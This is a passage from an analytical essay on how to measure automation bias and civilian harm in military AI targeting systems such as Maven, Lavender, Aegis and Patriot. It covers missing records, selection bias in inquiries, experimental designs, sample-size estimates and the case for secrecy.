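- the review time
- the decision, and any later override
- the workload, such as how many other recommendations were waiting
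- the ground truth, meaning what the target actually was, established independently of the machine and the operator

Following wrong advice may have been reasonable if the operator never saw evidence against it. Workload records help distinguish an operator who trusted the machine from one who had no time to question it. Omission errors, in which the operator misses a threat the system didn't flag, don't appear in a log of recommendations, so finding them requires a separate list of real threats.

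The table combines what earlier investigations established with guesses about what modern software normally stores.

| System | Known or likely records | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis | Tracks and most button presses in 1988; probably more on newer ships | The 1988 system did not save what the captain called up on his display; the Gettysburg report is heavily redacted |
| Patriot | Some data on each engagement in 2003 | The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the data often could not explain the friendly fire |
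| Lavender and Gospel | Scores, thresholds and the check of several hundred names; probably file-access records | All secret; Israel may never have established who died in many strikes |
| Maven Smart System | Probably each step from detection to approval | Classified, and perhaps not linked to individual strikes |
| Ukrainian attack drones | Video until the link fails, sometimes film from a second drone | The explosion usually destroys anything stored on board |

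The entry for Maven is an inference from the digital "workflow" that Lyngaas describes, since software that passes a detection from one person to the next normally stores each step. But the military told Airwars it had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had supported one particular strike. Either the military did not keep a record linking the recommendation to the strike, or its spokesperson could not see that record.

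American law may require some of these records. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the annual defence bill, then about to pass, that would require the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of their AI. The requirement may not cover Maven for long, because a Pentagon memo of March 2026 moved oversight of the system from an intelligence agency to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

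Newer projects may not keep such records either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so the survey is better evidence that future records may be missing than that existing ones are. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs that make the outputs of decision-support systems explainable and auditable, and to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target.

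### Three ways to misread the records

Investigators mostly look at disasters. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, operators catch 950, and five of the remaining 50 cause disasters large enough for an inquiry. The inquiries will find that the operator followed wrong advice in every case, as they would if operators had caught none of the 1,000. The reports on Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries are therefore good evidence of how a human check can fail, but almost no evidence of how often it does. Refusals are even harder to study, because an officer who wrongly rejects a valid target seldom leaves anything to investigate.

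A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. If operators approve 95 of 100 recommendations, the machine may have been right 95 times and the operators may have rejected all five errors. But the machine may also have been right only 70 times, with operators approving 25 of its 30 errors. Short review times, such as the 20 seconds reported from Gaza, are ambiguous in the same way.

Damage assessment can also repeat the mistake that led to the strike. If analysts look up a destroyed building in the database that wrongly listed it as military, they will record a success. Suppose 5 of 100 strikes hit the wrong building, and analysts who rely on the original data notice only one of those errors. The official error rate would be 1% instead of 5%, and a study that used the official assessments as ground truth would count four commission errors as correct decisions.

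A separate assessment of civilian harm could catch some of these if it used other sources, but the American military has cut back the work that would produce such an assessment.

### The civilian-harm database

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The plan included a data platform on which every command would record incidents in a standard format. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had completed none of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline (DoD OIG, 2026).

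The Army stopped funding the platform in 2025. It was meant to support three of the nine purposes Congress had given the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's hub for this work. The review is inconsistent about how close the platform was to working. The main text says it had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but an appendix says user testing had found it unusable, with serious problems in its data management and interfaces. The Army had finished three of five planned test releases, so perhaps the developers still expected to fix it in time.

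A working platform could have supplied part of the ground truth, but it could not have measured automation bias by itself. It would have held reports of harm but not the thousands of recommendations that led to no reported harm, and someone would have had to match each incident to the targeting software's log. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the review came out, the top American commander for the Iran war said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

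The inspector general's other findings would complicate any study. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, had not standardised how confident a commander must be that a target is what it seems. Two commands could both record a "positive identification" but mean different levels of certainty. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology. The Joint Staff had also set no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as what questions to answer and what sources to consult. This makes it easier for assessors to rely on the data used to decide on the strike.

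Some of these problems predate the recent cuts. In 2021 the same office found that CENTCOM could not show that its subordinate commands had followed policy, because paperwork on civilian casualties was incomplete.

The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, replied that the department was obeying the law because it had appointed the required official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed and listed both the review's recommendations as unresolved. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, relaying reporting by The Intercept, says the center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and those who remain may not investigate the Minab strike.

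Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, and the center's former head of harm assessments called the office's report a "whitewash". But if the office was inclined to be lenient, its findings about lost staff and funding are more believable.

The center also developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in one Army exercise, according to The Intercept (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the assistant's assessments were as accurate as those staff used to write, which is important if the assistant's are to replace them.

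### Experiments in exercises and in the field

Some studies could avoid investigating every past strike. The most direct is to seed an exercise with recommendations that the organisers know are wrong, as airports do with fictional bombs, and count how many the operators approve. The organisers can also hide some real targets from the software to measure omission errors. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, so an outdated entry that fits a plausible photograph is a much better test than a tractor labelled as a tank. The mistakes also have to be fairly rare, or operators will learn to distrust a machine they would trust in the field. Seeding live operations would be dangerous, because somebody might attack the false target before the organisers could withdraw it.

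A command can also run software while hiding its recommendations from a human team that works as usual. This shows how often the software is right and what people decide without it. To measure its influence, a second team has to judge the same cases with the recommendations visible. Suppose the software is wrong in 400 cases, and the team without advice makes the same mistake in 20 of them, while the team with advice does so in 60. The advice then accounts for about 40 mistakes, or 10% of the cases. Without the first team for comparison, all 60 would look like automation bias, although people would have made some of those mistakes without advice.

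Introducing the software to different units at different times, in random order, would be a better way to measure its effect on civilians. If 12 units received it three at a time, every three months, a change in the rules of engagement during the rollout would affect units with and without the software at once. No such comparison was available in Somalia. Shabibi, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), considered it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

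Armies are well placed to run such trials because, as Kahn points out, they have unusual control over their users through testing, policy and training. Commanders may object to leaving some units without a useful tool, but units often have to wait for equipment and trainers anyway. It is too late to run a trial of Maven as a whole, because every American combatant command already has it, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon could still stagger new features, such as summaries written by a language model.

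Independent reviewers could also check a random sample of approvals, using sources the software did not have and without seeing its confidence scores. They should sample rejections too, to learn about valid targets that were lost. Some cases will remain unresolved. If 20 of 400 approvals were wrong and another 40 were unresolved, the error rate would be between 5% and 15%. Dropping the unresolved cases would give 5.6%, which is probably too low, because a strike that leaves no witnesses is hard to check whether or not it hit the right people.

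### How many wrong recommendations a study needs

Suppose that one group of operators follows 4% of wrong recommendations and another follows 9%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.91] ÷ (0.09 − 0.04)² ≈ 380

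If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each group has to review about 7,600 recommendations to encounter 380 wrong ones. Detecting a larger difference between the groups takes far fewer recommendations.

| Rates of following wrong advice | Wrong recommendations per group | All recommendations per group, if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% and 9% | 380 | 7,600 | 38,000 |
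| 8% and 18% (about the gap between cadets and public) | 180 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| 17% and 46% (the gap in the phishing trial) | 40 | 800 | 4,000 |

A busy army would produce this many recommendations quickly. At the 1,000 an hour that Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed for Maven, the 15,200 needed for both groups in the first row would take about 15 hours. Finding out which of them were wrong would take much longer. At half an hour each, it would take 7,600 hours, and many targets would need far more than half an hour. Seeded errors avoid this checking because the organisers know the answers in advance.

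The calculation assumes that every decision is independent, which is false if a few operators make all of them, because an operator who trusts the AI on one decision tends to trust it on others. If decisions by the same operator have a modest correlation of 0.05, and each operator sees 19 wrong recommendations, each group would need 38 operators and about 720 wrong recommendations instead of 380. With only 20 operators in a group, each would have to see about 360 wrong recommendations, and with 10, no number of recommendations would be enough.

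A study should recruit more operators before it collects more decisions from each. In an exercise with 1% seeded errors and two minutes per recommendation, each operator would need about 63 hours, or eight working days, to encounter 19 errors. That is a large commitment for 76 people, but armies hold exercises of this length. Having each operator work under both conditions would further reduce the number of operators needed, because a person's tendency to trust the system would affect both conditions equally.

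### Results that would settle the disputes

| Disputed question | Evidence needed | Result for one side | Result for the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did reviewers in Gaza catch Lavender's errors? | Their decisions on a random sample of names whose status others have since established | Yes: they rejected most wrong names and few right ones | No: they approved right and wrong names about equally often |
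| Did AI help choose the school in Minab? | Maven's log and dated copies of the target list | Yes: Maven proposed or ranked the site before officers approved it | No: planners took it from an old list without Maven |
| Did haste defeat the last checks there? | Review times and file-access records for all targets that day | Yes: reviewers with more time caught similar errors | No: they missed such errors however long they had |
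| Did Maven make strikes in Somalia safer? | A list of the strikes that used it | Yes: they harmed civilians less often than other strikes under the same rules | No: they did so as often or more often |
| Did software label the American jets as a threat to Gettysburg? | The ship's console recordings | Yes: the label appeared before anyone entered one | No: an operator entered it |
| Did Patriot invent the missile near Karbala in 2003? | The battery's radar data | Yes: the track was somewhere the F/A-18 was not | No: the track followed the F/A-18 |
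| Would better training have prevented the Patriot shootdowns? | The same false tracks shown to crews with short and long training | Yes: well-trained crews hold fire more often and still stop real missiles | No: both groups fire about equally often |
| Do soldiers resist wrong advice better than the older experiments suggest? | Seeded errors from a reliable system in a realistic exercise | Yes: they make few more mistakes than soldiers without advice | No: they make many more |
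| Does last-stage guidance raise drone hit rates to 70–80%? | Randomly assigned guidance, counting every launch | Yes: 70–80% of guided launches hit | No: far fewer do, or the figure covers only drones that achieved a lock |

Investigators should decide what counts as "most" or "about equally" before they open the records, or each side could claim that an intermediate result supports its view. For instance, if reviewers in Gaza rejected 30% of wrong names and 5% of right ones, they caught some errors but still approved most of the wrongly marked men.

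### The case for secrecy

Armies have good reasons to keep much of this secret. An enemy who knows what the software looks for can hide those signs, and one who knows that the software often fails in snow can move when it snows. Knowing how long operators spend on each recommendation would help an enemy estimate how many decoys would overwhelm them. Even a list of confirmed mistakes could reveal which informants or intercepted phones had led to the targets.

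Aggregate figures are safer to publish but can still help an enemy. If an army published its error rate every month, an enemy could introduce a new decoy in March and see in April whether errors had risen. A small total for one area might also let the enemy recognise a particular strike. An army could avoid both problems by combining several regions and releasing the figures once a year, after a delay. It could report how often operators followed right and wrong recommendations without naming the types of target, the confidence threshold or the conditions in which the software fails. Rounded figures would be enough, since the public debate does not depend on whether operators followed 11% or 13% of wrong recommendations.

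Even with these precautions, the public would have to trust whoever calculated the figures. Inspectors with security clearances could check the figures against the original logs and publish whether they matched. The Pentagon set a precedent for disclosing much more after the Vincennes shootdown, when it released a detailed timeline from Aegis, then one of its most advanced combat systems, and corrected its first account.

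Recent practice has been less open. DoD OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a related advisory from February 2026, is classified, and DoD OIG lists no redacted version. Parts of it may deserve protection, but it is hard to see why every recommendation about terminology would. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the congressional hearing in September that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments, according to Military Times. Such disclosures are valuable, but they cover scandals more often than routine decisions, so they have the same selection problem as official inquiries.

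At the same hearing, Steven Feldstein proposed that the Pentagon collect data from its operations and later check whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified the intended targets. The inspector general may soon be able to start. In May, DoD OIG (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, selects and strikes its targets. That evaluation could include a random sample of approvals and rejections. But Truthout reports that the command told Airwars it lacked the infrastructure to handle reports of civilian casualties, so the inspectors would probably have to find much of the ground truth themselves.
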